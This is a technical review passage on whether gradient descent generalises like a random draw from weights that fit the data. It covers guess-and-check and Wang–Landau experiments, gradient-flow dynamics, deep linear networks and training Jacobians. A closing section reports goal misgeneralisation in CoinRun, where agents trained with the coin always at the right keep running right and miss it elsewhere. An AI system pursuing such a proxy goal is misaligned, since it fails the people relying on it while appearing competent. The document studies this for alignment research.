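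Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with a small convolutional network and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks that fit the images for each method. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1. With that initialisation, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which uses smaller weights in layers with more inputs, SGD rose to 96.3% while guess and check stayed about the same.

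The cause is that the gradient vanishes too early. Let z be the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the output for the wrong one. The cross-entropy gradient for that example is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), which is 0.27 at z = 1 and about 2 × 10^(−9) at z = 20. Large initial weights produce large outputs, so training almost stops once the network classifies every image correctly, even if the decision boundary passes very near some of them. With smaller initial weights, the gradient stays large enough to keep moving the boundary away from the images. Rescaling a layer changes the size of z but not its sign, so it has no effect on guess and check.

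Peleg and Hein also dispute the correction for scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, where a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This product can grow with width even when the function gets no steeper. A k × k identity matrix, for example, leaves its input unchanged but has a norm of √k. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the network's output at any training or test image. Comparing networks of equal corrected loss, they found that guess and check improved with width under Chiang and colleagues' correction but got worse under their own. Average test accuracy, which needs no correction, hardly changed with width. These results remove the main support for Chiang and colleagues' claim that widening a network enlarges the volume of its good solutions.

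In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, and the final networks were indistinguishable from those that SGD reached from an ordinary start. If SGD sampled uniformly from the weights that fit, average test accuracy would not have changed, so with 16 images SGD doesn't behave like a random draw from those weights.

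This result does not quite refute the strong volume hypothesis, because guess and check treats all fitting weights alike, while the posterior ρ(w)·e^(−L(w)) favours those with lower loss. A network that barely classifies 16 images correctly has a total loss of up to 16·ln 2, and a very confident one has a loss near zero, so the posterior can favour the confident network's weights by a factor of up to 2^16, or 65,536. Peleg and Hein's experiments do show that fitting the data is not enough to explain how well SGD generalises from so few examples.

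### Wang–Landau sampling

Guess and check soon becomes impossible as the training set grows, and Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 images. Wang–Landau sampling, introduced in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy, can handle larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues used it on networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. When A equals the size of the training set, the value of Q with the largest g gives the typical test accuracy of a random network that fits the training set.

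The method works by finding out how much a random walk needs to favour rare cases to visit them as often as common ones. Suppose 99 of 100 settings belong to one cell, meaning one pair of accuracies, and a single setting belongs to another. A plain random walk spends 1% of its time in the rare cell. If it favours the rare cell by 99 to 1, it spends half its time in each, and the 99 gives the ratio of the cells' sizes. The steps are:

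1. Set g to 1 in every cell, and choose a factor f, initially e ≈ 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and find the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply g in the current cell by f, whether or not the walk has moved.
5. Once all the cells have had a similar number of visits, reset the visit counts and replace f with √f. Repeat until f is almost exactly 1.

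Each visit multiplies a cell's estimate by f, so at f = e, a thousand extra visits to one cell record a ratio of e^1000 between it and another. Counting random draws could never reveal a ratio that large.

The calculation is still slow. Pakman and colleagues' longest run took 645 hours, or 27 days, even though they divided the work among several walks covering overlapping ranges of accuracy. They also restricted the walks to weights with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-point window, which they chose from trial runs. The method could therefore miss a second peak outside the window, or a group of solutions that the walks could reach only by passing through weights with more than five training errors.

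Two groups had already used methods of this family and found evidence for the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied Wang–Landau sampling to a small fully connected network on a two-dimensional spiral of points. Most of the weights that fit the training data had very high test accuracy, especially in deeper networks. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined Wang–Landau sampling with molecular dynamics, which moves continuous weights as if they were particles. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary of the results, typical weights at low training loss did as well as or better than carefully tuned SGD in many classification and regression tasks. The journal version of *High-entropy Advantage* (2026) adds that the effect is stronger in narrower networks and,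 in one example, disappeared once the network was wide enough.

### Does more data close the gap?

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues used much larger datasets. Pakman and colleagues proposed that this difference explains the conflicting results, and tested the sizes in between. They trained on 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Their three convolutional networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights. For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a gradient method that stores continuous weights but rounds them to −1 or 1 when it computes the outputs.

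With the base network on MNIST, typical fitting weights scored 28.5% on test images at 30 training images, 66.6% at 300 and 75.0% at 600. Gradient descent on the full training set scored 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%. The table gives gradient descent's lead in percentage points for every network. The last two columns, calculated from the same accuracies, show how many mistakes typical fitting weights made for each mistake by gradient descent.

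| Dataset and network | Lead at 30 images | Lead at 300 | Lead at 600 | Error ratio at 30 | Error ratio at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
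| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

In every row, the lead was smaller at 600 images than at 30, but it never disappeared. It grew between 300 and 600 images in the deeper network on MNIST, and in three of the six rows when Pakman and colleagues used small batches instead of the full training set. All these increases are within the variation between training runs, so they may be noise.

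With more training data, the ratio of random fitting weights' error to gradient descent's error fell on Fashion-MNIST, as the proposed explanation requires, but rose on MNIST for all three networks. Gradient descent's lead in accuracy on MNIST shrank partly because both methods had fewer mistakes left to correct.

Full-batch gradient descent also beat the small-batch version in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The noise from small batches therefore does not explain gradient descent's lead over random sampling.

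There is a simple reason to expect random sampling to improve with more data. A network with test error r classifies m independent training examples correctly with probability (1 − r)^m. If ρ(r) is the share of all weights with test error r, the share of fitting weights with that error is roughly proportional to

ρ(r) · (1 − r)^m.

*Generalisation and the Risk–Entropy Curve* (2022) develops a theory of expected generalisation from the logarithm of ρ(r), following an approach that physicists took in the 1990s. Suppose one weight setting in a million has a test error of 10% and nearly all the rest have an error of 40%. A network chosen at random from those that fit 16 training examples is about 1,500 times as likely to have the higher error as the lower one. The two are equally likely at about 34 examples, and at 60 the lower error is about 37,000 times as likely. An optimiser that is itself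 biased towards good solutions therefore helps most when there are few examples. This fits the general trend in Pakman and colleagues' results, though it doesn't imply that the optimiser's advantage must disappear with more examples.

The results of Pakman and colleagues have not been fully reconciled with those of Yang and colleagues. Pakman and colleagues found gradient descent still ahead by 5 to 14 points at 600 images, whereas Yang and colleagues often found it level or behind. Reconciling the two results requires extrapolating to larger datasets and from binary weights to continuous ones. The two groups also selected weights differently. Pakman and colleagues counted every setting with no training errors, while Yang and colleagues looked at settings with low training loss, which also depends on how confident the network's answers are. This difference could explain part of the disagreement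 even if dataset size had no effect. An experiment that varied only dataset size, with continuous weights and a single rule for what counts as fitting, would help settle the question.

Networks trained by gradient descent can also generalise much worse than typical weights that fit the training data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a larger advantage for typical weights in networks that grok than earlier work had found on other tasks. It compares gradient descent to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass. The network gets stuck in a solution that fits the training data but does not generalise, and leaves it only slowly. An optimiser based on Wang–Landau sampling removed this delay and found solutions that generalise despite having large weights. In this case, the solution with more volume is the better one, but a prediction based on volume is wrong for a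 network that stops training early.

### When random fitting networks generalise

Theorists have proved that guess and check works under certain conditions. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) showed that typical fitting networks generalise if a narrow network could have produced the labels. Pakman and colleagues explain the underlying argument, which starts from the probability p that one random draw computes the correct function. That function fits any training set without label errors, so guess and check needs at most 1/p draws on average. A function with a test error above ε fits m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). The chance of accepting such a function before the correct one turns up is therefore at most e^(−εm)/p. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

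m ≥ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

If p is 2^(−1000), for instance, about 7,000 examples guarantee a test error below 10% with 99% confidence. The formula depends on the probability of the correct function, not on the number of weights, and that probability is much higher when many settings of a large network compute the function. The guarantee applies to the network that guess and check would eventually return, but this search is impractical because it could take 2^1000 draws.

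Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that guess and check can also fail where gradient descent succeeds. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a network has to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements. The network is a product of weight matrices, optionally with a nonlinear function between them. The unknown matrix has low rank, meaning its rows are all combinations of a few patterns. As the network gets wider, guess and check eventually does no better on the unmeasured parts of the matrix than a single random draw that ignores the data.

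For example, suppose all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are ½ and the training data include three of them. If the matrix has rank one, so that one row is a multiple of the other, the fourth entry must also be ½. In a two-layer network with no nonlinear function, each entry of the product of the two weight matrices is a sum of independent random terms, one for each hidden unit. As the width grows, the four entries approach independent normal variables, so in the limit knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth.

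This is the same infinite-width limit that Mingard and colleagues relied on, and it fails here because it leaves out feature learning. A finite network can learn the pattern shared by the rows as a feature in its hidden layer, but the posterior of an infinitely wide network treats the entries as unrelated and can't learn the pattern from any three of them. Alexander and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work which established that gradient descent from small initial weights generalises well in matrix factorisation. On a task like this, SGD would not be expected to match the Gaussian-process posterior closely, however many networks one trained.

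Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as the number of layers grows, provided the network has no nonlinear function and the Gaussian prior is suitably normalised. The reason is easiest to see when the unknown matrix has rank one. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so random draws already have the right structure. In their experiments, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent did well throughout.

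These theorems don't settle the dispute over image classifiers. The result on width covers activation functions for which changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output, such as tanh and sine, but not ReLU. The experiments with randomly chosen weights that fit the training data also give conflicting results about width and depth.

| Source | Setting | Effect of more width on random fitting networks | Effect of more depth |
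|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | ReLU networks, up to 32 images | Almost none | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Binary weights, 30 to 600 images | Better in five of six cases | Better in three cases, worse in three |
| *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* | Small network, spiral of points | Not reported | Better |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |

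Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to their very small training sets and don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Pakman and colleagues attribute the differences between their results and Peleg and Hein's to the particular networks and datasets. Until someone finds a rule that covers all four rows, we can't assume that a comparison between gradient descent and randomly sampled weights that fit the training data at one width and depth will hold at another.

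## Accounting for the initial weights and the course of training

Gradient descent starts from one setting of the weights and follows the slope of the loss, so its result also depends on the starting weights and the path taken, which don't affect a random draw from the weights that fit the data. The density ratio in Scherlis and Belrose's log-odds equation includes both effects.

### A larger region with a smaller basin

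Suppose a network has a single weight w, whose initial value is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The loss is zero when w is between −1.1 and −0.9 or between 1 and 2. Between these two regions, the loss peaks at w = 0.5 and falls towards each of them. It also rises as w moves below −1.1 or above 2.

This distribution gives the left-hand region a probability of 4.8% and the right-hand region 13.6%, so among weights with zero loss, the posterior gives the right-hand solution 74%. Gradient descent with small steps can only move downhill, so it reaches the right-hand region only from initial weights above 0.5. These have a probability of 31%, which makes the true odds 2.2 to 1 for the left. The volume odds are 2.8 to 1 for the right, so the density ratio favours the left by a factor of 6.3. Most of that factor comes from the wide slope between −0.9 and 0.5, where just over half of all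 runs start, all of which stop at −0.9.

Moving the ridge changes how often training reaches each solution without changing either region. If the ridge were just to the right of −0.9, training would reach the right-hand solution 82% of the time, but if it were just to the left of 1, training would reach that solution only 16% of the time. Its posterior probability would be 74% in both cases.

The width of the initial distribution affects both numbers.

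| Standard deviation of the initial weight | Right-hand solution, posterior | Right-hand solution, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 16% |
| 1 | 74% | 31% |
| 2 | 81% | 40% |

The volume hypothesis predicts the wrong winner in every row. The two columns still rise together, so an experimenter who checked only for a correlation would count this as a success for the hypothesis.

Having many weights doesn't necessarily help, because high dimension can magnify the density ratio as much as it magnifies differences in volume. If a network had 1,000 independent weights of this kind, the posterior odds that all of them are on the right rather than all on the left would be about 10^448 to 1. Under gradient descent, the odds would be about 10^350 to 1 in favor of the left.

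Basins and regions can still be similar in size in practice. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* defines the probability that an optimiser finds a function as a measure of the function's basin, so its counts of training outcomes measured basin size. On easy tasks, these measurements came close to the posterior. That agreement was found in those particular networks and doesn't follow from the sizes of the regions alone.

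### What gradient flow remembers

Training can also remember its start within a single region. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For the network that outputs a·b·x, with a correct slope of 1 and a loss of ½(ab − 1)², it changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Both a² and b² then change at the rate 2ab(1 − ab), so their difference a² − b² stays constant. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derive this from the rescaling symmetry of the loss. Each path follows a hyperbola until it meets the curve ab = 1, and the initial weights determine where that happens.

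| Initial (a, b) | a² − b² | Final (a, b) | Largest curvature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.24 | (1.06, 0.94) | 2.0 |
| (2, 0.1) | 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.5 |
| (3, 0) | 9 | (3.02, 0.33) | 9.2 |

All three networks compute the same function. The largest curvature at the end of training is √((a² − b²)² + 4), which depends only on the initial weights. The flatness of a trained network can therefore partly reflect its initial weights rather than what it has learned.

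The posterior is distributed along the same curve differently from the endpoints of gradient flow. If a and b start as independent standard normal variables, gradient flow ends at a point with curvature above √20 (about 4.5) in 6% of runs. Under a standard normal prior, about 9% of the posterior probability near slope 1 lies at such points. This difference doesn't affect behaviour, because every point on the curve gives the same outputs.

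Weight decay gradually removes the influence of the initial weights. Adding ½γ(a² + b²) to the loss makes a² − b² shrink as e^(−2γt), so with γ = 0.001 it halves about every 350 units of time.

### Why SGD is not a posterior sampler

Without noise, gradient descent contracts the cloud of weights much faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, as in the bowl ½(x² + 4y²). SGD does add noise, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* works out the distribution it settles into near a minimum. Along a direction with curvature κ, when the noise in different directions is independent, the variance of the weights is

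ηc / (2Sκ),

where η is the step size, S is the batch size and c is the variance of one example's gradient in that direction. The posterior from n examples has variance 1/(nκ) under a flat prior. If c is the same in every direction, choosing η = 2S/(nc) makes the two equal. With 60,000 examples, batches of 100 and c = 1, that step size is about 0.0033.

If c is proportional to κ, so that noise is stronger in steeper directions, the variance is the same in every direction. SGD's cloud in the bowl is then round, while the posterior is twice as wide along x as along y. No single step size can make the two shapes match, and neither can momentum, since it changes only the scale of the cloud.

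The formula also requires positive curvature in every direction and nearly constant noise. More importantly, it describes only the end of training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* distinguishes this final phase from an early search phase, which is hard to describe in general and often violates these assumptions. A run usually settles on a region during the search phase, so even a good approximation near the minimum is little help in predicting how likely a run is to reach each region.

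In the a·b example, one SGD step adds ηg·b to a and ηg·a to b, where g is the batch average of (y − abx)x. Each step therefore multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g². With η = 0.01 and g = 1, the factor is 0.9999, so a² − b² shrinks very slowly from its initial value. If the labels contain no errors, g goes to zero as the slope ab approaches 1, so SGD's noise vanishes and the weights stop changing.

If the labels are noisy, g keeps fluctuating, and a² − b² shrinks until a and b are equal in size, which happens at the flattest point on the curve. With η = 0.01 and an average g² of 0.1, a² − b² takes about 69,000 steps to halve. A posterior sampler would instead keep moving along the curve, visiting each part in proportion to its posterior probability.

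*Almost Bayesian* proposes correcting the posterior by weighting each state by how easily SGD can reach it. In a patch of parameter space where the effective diffusion coefficient D is roughly constant, the long-run density is proportional to e^(−γL/D), where L is the loss and γ is a constant of the model (not the weight decay above). D is smaller in patches that are harder to diffuse through. The formula gives relative densities only within one patch. Comparing two patches also requires knowing how much probability reached each, which depends on the initial weights.

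### What Langevin noise would change

SGLD adds noise of equal strength in every direction, even when the network fits the data. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies what such noise does to weights that already have zero loss, in the limit where the gradient is much stronger than the noise.

For example, the loss a²b⁴ is zero along the line a = 0, where λ = 1/2, and along the line b = 0, where λ = 1/4. If the weights start at (0, 0.1), gradient flow never moves them, because the gradient there is zero.

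With Langevin noise, a fluctuates around zero. Let β be the strength of the gradient relative to the noise. Since the loss a²b⁴ is quadratic in a, β times the loss averages ½. The gradient pushes b at the rate −4βa²b³, which equals −4/b times β times the loss and so averages −2/b. This pull towards zero exists because a can fluctuate more widely when b is small. At b = 0.1 the pull is 20, and it grows without limit as b shrinks, so the weights reach the line b = 0 and stay on it, moving back and forth along it.

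Larsson's general result suggests that, for any analytic loss, the weights also move through the zero-loss set towards points with smaller λ, or with larger multiplicity at equal λ, and end in the most degenerate part they can reach without leaving the set. The initial weights would then have much less effect on where the weights end up within a connected part of the set, but they still determine which connected part that is.

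A sampler at finite β can eventually cross a ridge, but the expected time grows roughly exponentially with the ridge's height. If the total loss on the ridge is 20 nats higher than in the low-loss regions, crossing takes on the order of e^20, or about 500 million, times as long as it would without the ridge.

Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting process but does not prove that the weights converge to it. The argument also requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and does not cover the uneven noise of ordinary SGD. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found the opposite behavior in SGD, which slows down along degenerate directions and can get stuck where a Bayesian learner would not. Larsson's result is therefore better evidence about SGLD than about the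 way most networks are trained.

### The staircase in deep linear networks

The best-understood example of a training path comes from deep linear networks. Saxe and colleagues consider a network with two weight matrices and inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They break the correct matrix into modes, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with a strength s. If the initial weights line up with the modes and the two layers start in balance, each mode develops separately. The strength u that the network has learned for a mode follows

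du/dt = 2u(s − u).

When u is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its size, so it stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to s. If it starts at u₀, it reaches half its final value at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

| Initial strength u₀ | Time for a mode with s = 2 | Time for a mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−12) | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| 10^(−6) | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.1 |

The network learns the stronger mode first. A mode of strength s takes about 2.2/s units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of that strength. When both modes start at u₀ = 10^(−6), the strong one is almost fully learned at time 4.2 and the weak one has hardly begun to rise before 5.8, so the loss stays nearly flat in between. With u₀ = 0.1, the two rises overlap and there is no plateau.

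During a plateau the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. These networks have no local minima other than the global ones, so a network trained for long enough learns every mode that its hidden layer has room for. The initial scale then affects only when it learns them. But if training stops at time 5, a network that started at 10^(−6) has learned only the strong mode, while one that started at 0.1 has learned both. Predicting the behaviour of a network stopped early therefore requires knowing the starting scale and the length of training as well as any volumes.

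Saxe and colleagues found similar curves when the network started from small random weights not aligned with the modes, and also for a tanh network on the same task. They expected the match with the nonlinear network to depend on the problem.

Corlouer and colleagues added SGD's noise to this model. In a two-layer network without label noise, the variance of the noise along a mode is proportional to u²(s − u)², so it is zero at the saddle and at the solution, and largest when the mode is half learned. In their experiments, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, but more slowly. Without label noise, the learned strength ended at a single value, which the theory also predicts for gradient flow. Simulations with equal noise in all directions gave a wider spread of final values. Label noise also widened SGD's final distribution, which became roughly normal.

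The model predicted the speed of learning less accurately. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, compared with 30 in the continuous-time simulation. The derivation also assumes balanced, aligned weights, though the main patterns still appeared when the weights were only approximately balanced and aligned.

### Why λ has no definition at a saddle

The definition of λ fails at the plateaus, which would otherwise be a natural place to test whether training trades loss against λ. The definition relies on the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the solution's, and this volume has to shrink to zero with ε, which doesn't happen near a saddle. For example, the loss ½(ab − 1)² has a saddle at the origin, and nearby weights with ab > 0 have a lower loss. These weights fill half of any small disc around the origin, so at least half the disc counts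 toward the volume however small ε is.

Levine calls the resulting open problem "opposing staircases". The task is to find a suitable replacement for λ at each saddle of a deep linear network, and to prove or refute that this quantity increases at every step as the loss falls.

There is some reason to expect λ to rise from one plateau to the next. In the network with two 10 × 10 matrices, λ is 37.5 when the correct matrix is zero, and the known formula gives 40 when its rank is 1, 42 when it is 2, and 50 when it is 10. Each learned mode adds one to the rank, so λ would rise with each mode if every plateau were the correct answer to its own problem. But the plateaus all belong to one problem, in which they are wrong answers, so these values may not apply to them.

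Levine suggests one candidate, the exponent of ε in the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For the saddle at the origin in the a·b example, these are roughly the weights with |ab| < ε. Their area in the square from −1 to 1 is 4ε(1 + ln(1/ε)), so the exponent is 1. At the solution ab = 1, the exponent is 1/2, so in this smallest case the candidate decreases from the saddle to the solution, although the conjecture requires it to increase.

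Larger networks have a related problem. Near a saddle with both rising and falling directions, the weights with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface with one dimension fewer than the parameter space. A thin layer around this surface has a volume at least proportional to ε, so the exponent can't exceed 1 at any of these saddles, however many modes the network has learned. A staircase that climbs from 37.5 to 50 would therefore have to measure a different quantity. Levine also proposes running the existing estimator of λ along a simulated staircase, which is possible because the calculation works at any setting of the weights.

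### The scale of the initial weights

The scale of the initial weights can also affect what the network has learned by the end of training. In the a·b example, a can represent a feature that the network computes from the input, and b the weight that reads it out. From (10, 0), gradient flow ends at about (10.0005, 0.1), so training mainly changes b and the feature hardly changes. From (0.01, 0), it ends near (1, 1), so the feature grows a hundredfold. Researchers call training lazy when the features stay nearly fixed and rich when they change. Corlouer and colleagues list the variance of the initial weights and the width of the network among the settings that determine whether training is lazy or rich.

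With one input, both kinds of training find the same slope. With two inputs, they can find different functions. Suppose the network outputs a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and the only training example has inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 and a correct output of 2. Many pairs of slopes fit it exactly. If a₁ and a₂ start at A, and b₁ and b₂ start at zero, then each a² − b² stays at A² and gradient flow ends at these slopes:

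| Initial size A | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.005 |

A network that starts with large weights uses both inputs in proportion to their size, while one that starts with small weights relies almost entirely on x₁. On a new example with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first network outputs 0.40 and the last outputs 0.005, although all four fit the training data perfectly.

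In this example, the posterior agrees with training better at small scales. Under a narrow normal prior of standard deviation σ, the density of a slope s falls off roughly as e^(−|s|/σ²), so the posterior also concentrates near slopes of 1 and 0. Under a wide prior, the posterior spreads over a long range of slopes that fit the data, while gradient flow from large initial weights always gives about 0.80 and 0.40.

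The scale of the initial weights also has large effects in image classifiers. Peleg and Hein, and separately Mingard and colleagues, found cases in which large initial weights harmed generalisation, although the scale hardly affected which functions random draws of the weights produce. Scale may also affect grokking. Corlouer and colleagues mention the hypothesis that a network groks when it moves from lazy to rich training, which would explain why the delay before it generalises depends on the initial weights.

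### What differs between random seeds

Even with the scale fixed, runs with different random seeds can end differently, as in Wang and Murfet's bracket task. The seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the batches. Levine gives another example, in which networks learn the multiplication table of a finite group. They build their answers from components called irreducible representations, and the seed affects which ones they use. Another of Levine's open problems is to use the width and weight decay to predict the probability of each possible selection.

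Batch noise does not always cause such differences. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vyas and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks and transformers on a constant supply of new data. Runs that switched from high to low noise partway through ended at the same solution as runs with low noise throughout, suggesting that noise had little lasting effect in that setting.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured how changes to the initial weights affect the final weights. For the small digit classifier with 4,810 weights, they computed the derivative of every final weight with respect to every initial weight. The matrix of these derivatives, called the training Jacobian, describes how training stretches or shrinks a tiny ball of starting points.

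Training stretched about 500 directions, some by orders of magnitude, and clearly shrank about 750. In about 3,000 directions, which Belrose and Scherlis call the bulk, training left a change to the initial weights almost unaltered. In a typical bulk direction, this held for changes spanning seven orders of magnitude.

Changes along the bulk had almost no effect on the network's outputs for test digits, but they did affect its outputs for white noise and for digits with inverted colours. Two networks can therefore produce similar outputs on ordinary test data while retaining differences from their initial weights that affect their outputs on other inputs. The bulk was similar for different seeds, and even for shuffled labels, but it almost disappeared when white noise replaced the training images, so it seems to depend mainly on the structure of the inputs.

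These measurements help to locate the density ratio. If a run takes initial weights w₀ to final weights w₁, and J is the training Jacobian, then near that run the density of trained networks relative to the initial distribution is

f(w₁) = ρ(w₀) / (ρ(w₁) · |det J|).

Here ρ is the initial density, and the formula assumes that no other initial weights lead to the same final weights. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the stretching factors. A bulk direction contributes a factor of 1, and the weights barely move along it, so it has almost no effect on the density ratio. In this network, most of the distortion would have to come from the other roughly 1,800 directions.

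### Measuring the starts that lead to a behaviour

Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the initial weights that lead to a given behaviour, rather than the final weights that produce it. For a trained network, this would mean estimating the prior probability of the region around its initial weights from which training leads to the same behaviour. They suggest the training Jacobian, J, as a possible tool. Where training shrinks distances in every direction, a small region of final weights comes from a much larger region of initial weights. For the bowl-shaped loss ½(x² + 4y²), |det J| at time 1 is e^(−5), so the initial region has about 150 times the area of the final one.

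The Jacobian describes only the immediate surroundings of one set of initial weights. In the one-weight example, the Jacobian for a run that began at 0.4 would not reveal the ridge at 0.5. Finding the edge of a basin requires larger changes to the initial weights and a new training run for each. With 100 random directions and 20 runs per direction, the search would take 2,000 runs, and it would probably underestimate the volume for the same reason that local volume estimates do. Training 2,000 networks from fresh random weights would give a usable estimate of the probability of any behaviour that occurs in more than about 1% of runs, so the proposal is more attractive for behaviours too rare to count this way.

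The size of the Jacobian is another obstacle. It has 23 million entries for the digit classifier, but would have about 10^15 for Pythia 31M. Belrose and Scherlis suggest that randomised methods, which avoid computing the whole matrix, might make the calculation feasible for larger networks.

The measure of a basin is the probability that training reaches it, so the proposal predicts no more than counting the outcomes of training would. Scherlis and Belrose intend the proposal as a check on the volume hypothesis. Comparing the measure of the starting points with the measure of the final region would show how large the density ratio is for a particular behaviour.

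A forecast made before training needs quantities computed from the initial weights and the data, such as the conserved difference a² − b² or the strengths of the modes in a deep linear network. For the digit classifier, Belrose and Scherlis calculated how an untrained network's outputs on test images respond to small changes in its weights, and found about 600 directions with almost no effect. These directions overlapped strongly with the bulk. An experimenter can therefore identify, before training, some of the directions along which training will barely change the weights, but can't tell from this which solution training will find in the remaining directions.

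## Extending the prediction to situations absent from training

The experiments that compared gradient descent with random draws tested networks on images from the same source as the training images. Predictions matter more for situations absent from the training data, because an ordinary test set omits them too. Two networks with the same training loss and test accuracy can behave in opposite ways in those situations.

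### What λ leaves out

Watanabe's result that the expected excess loss falls as λ/n applies only to new data from the same source as the training data. A network that makes mistakes on 0.1% of inputs from that source could still fail every time in a situation that accounts for one input in 1,000. If another source produces each kind of input at most ten times as often as the original does, the network's error rate on that source is at most 1%. The 0.1% error rate gives no such limit for a situation that never occurs in the original source, because the ratio of the two frequencies is then infinite.

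The value of λ also does not measure behaviour in such situations, because the loss that defines λ is an average over the source of the training data, and an input that never occurs there adds nothing to it. Two solutions that differ only on such inputs can still have different values of λ, because they are in different parts of parameter space, so a volume theory can favour one over the other. But Levine points out that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one. It could be a shortcut that gives the same answers on the training data and fails elsewhere.

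### The coin game

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "move right" and "reach the coin" earned the same reward. When the coin was somewhere else, agents still played competently but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

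Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent becomes unable to play at all, for example because the contrast of the image has changed. In the coin game, the agent's skills carry over to the new levels, but it pursues the wrong goal.

An agent that runs right will sometimes collect the coin on the way, so we can't tell from its success rate alone which rule it follows. *CoinRun* (2023) compares a trained agent with a baseline that cycles randomly through three rightward moves. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, which it could have achieved just by learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

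More varied training levels reduce the problem. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agents missed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over just the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. A rule such as "seek the coin only near the right-hand end" would also have worked on those levels, but training did not produce it.

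A volume theory would need the prior probability of each rule, among the weights that play the training levels well, to give the odds between the two. Researchers would have to choose test levels on which the rules require different moves, and decide how to classify agents that follow neither rule consistently. Random weights would almost never produce a competent player, so the estimates would have to come from the regions of weight space around trained agents. One could train an agent on randomly placed coins until it reliably seeks them, then measure its local volume or λ on the original levels, where an agent that only runs right does just as well. Estimating the density ratio would still require training many agents from different initial weights.

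*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* gives some reason to expect "move right" to have more volume. In image classification, it found less volume around solutions trained on larger datasets. If agents trained on more varied levels also occupy less volume on the original levels, the volume hypothesis would explain what Langosco and colleagues saw.

### Linear policies and networks of finite width

Levine reduces the coin game to one dimension and poses it as an open problem. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate optimal play, with the coin placed at random in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over the random initial weights, that the trained network moves right when the coin is to the left. For linear policies, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, Levine states a theorem that the input encoding determines the outcome regardless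 of the initial weights.

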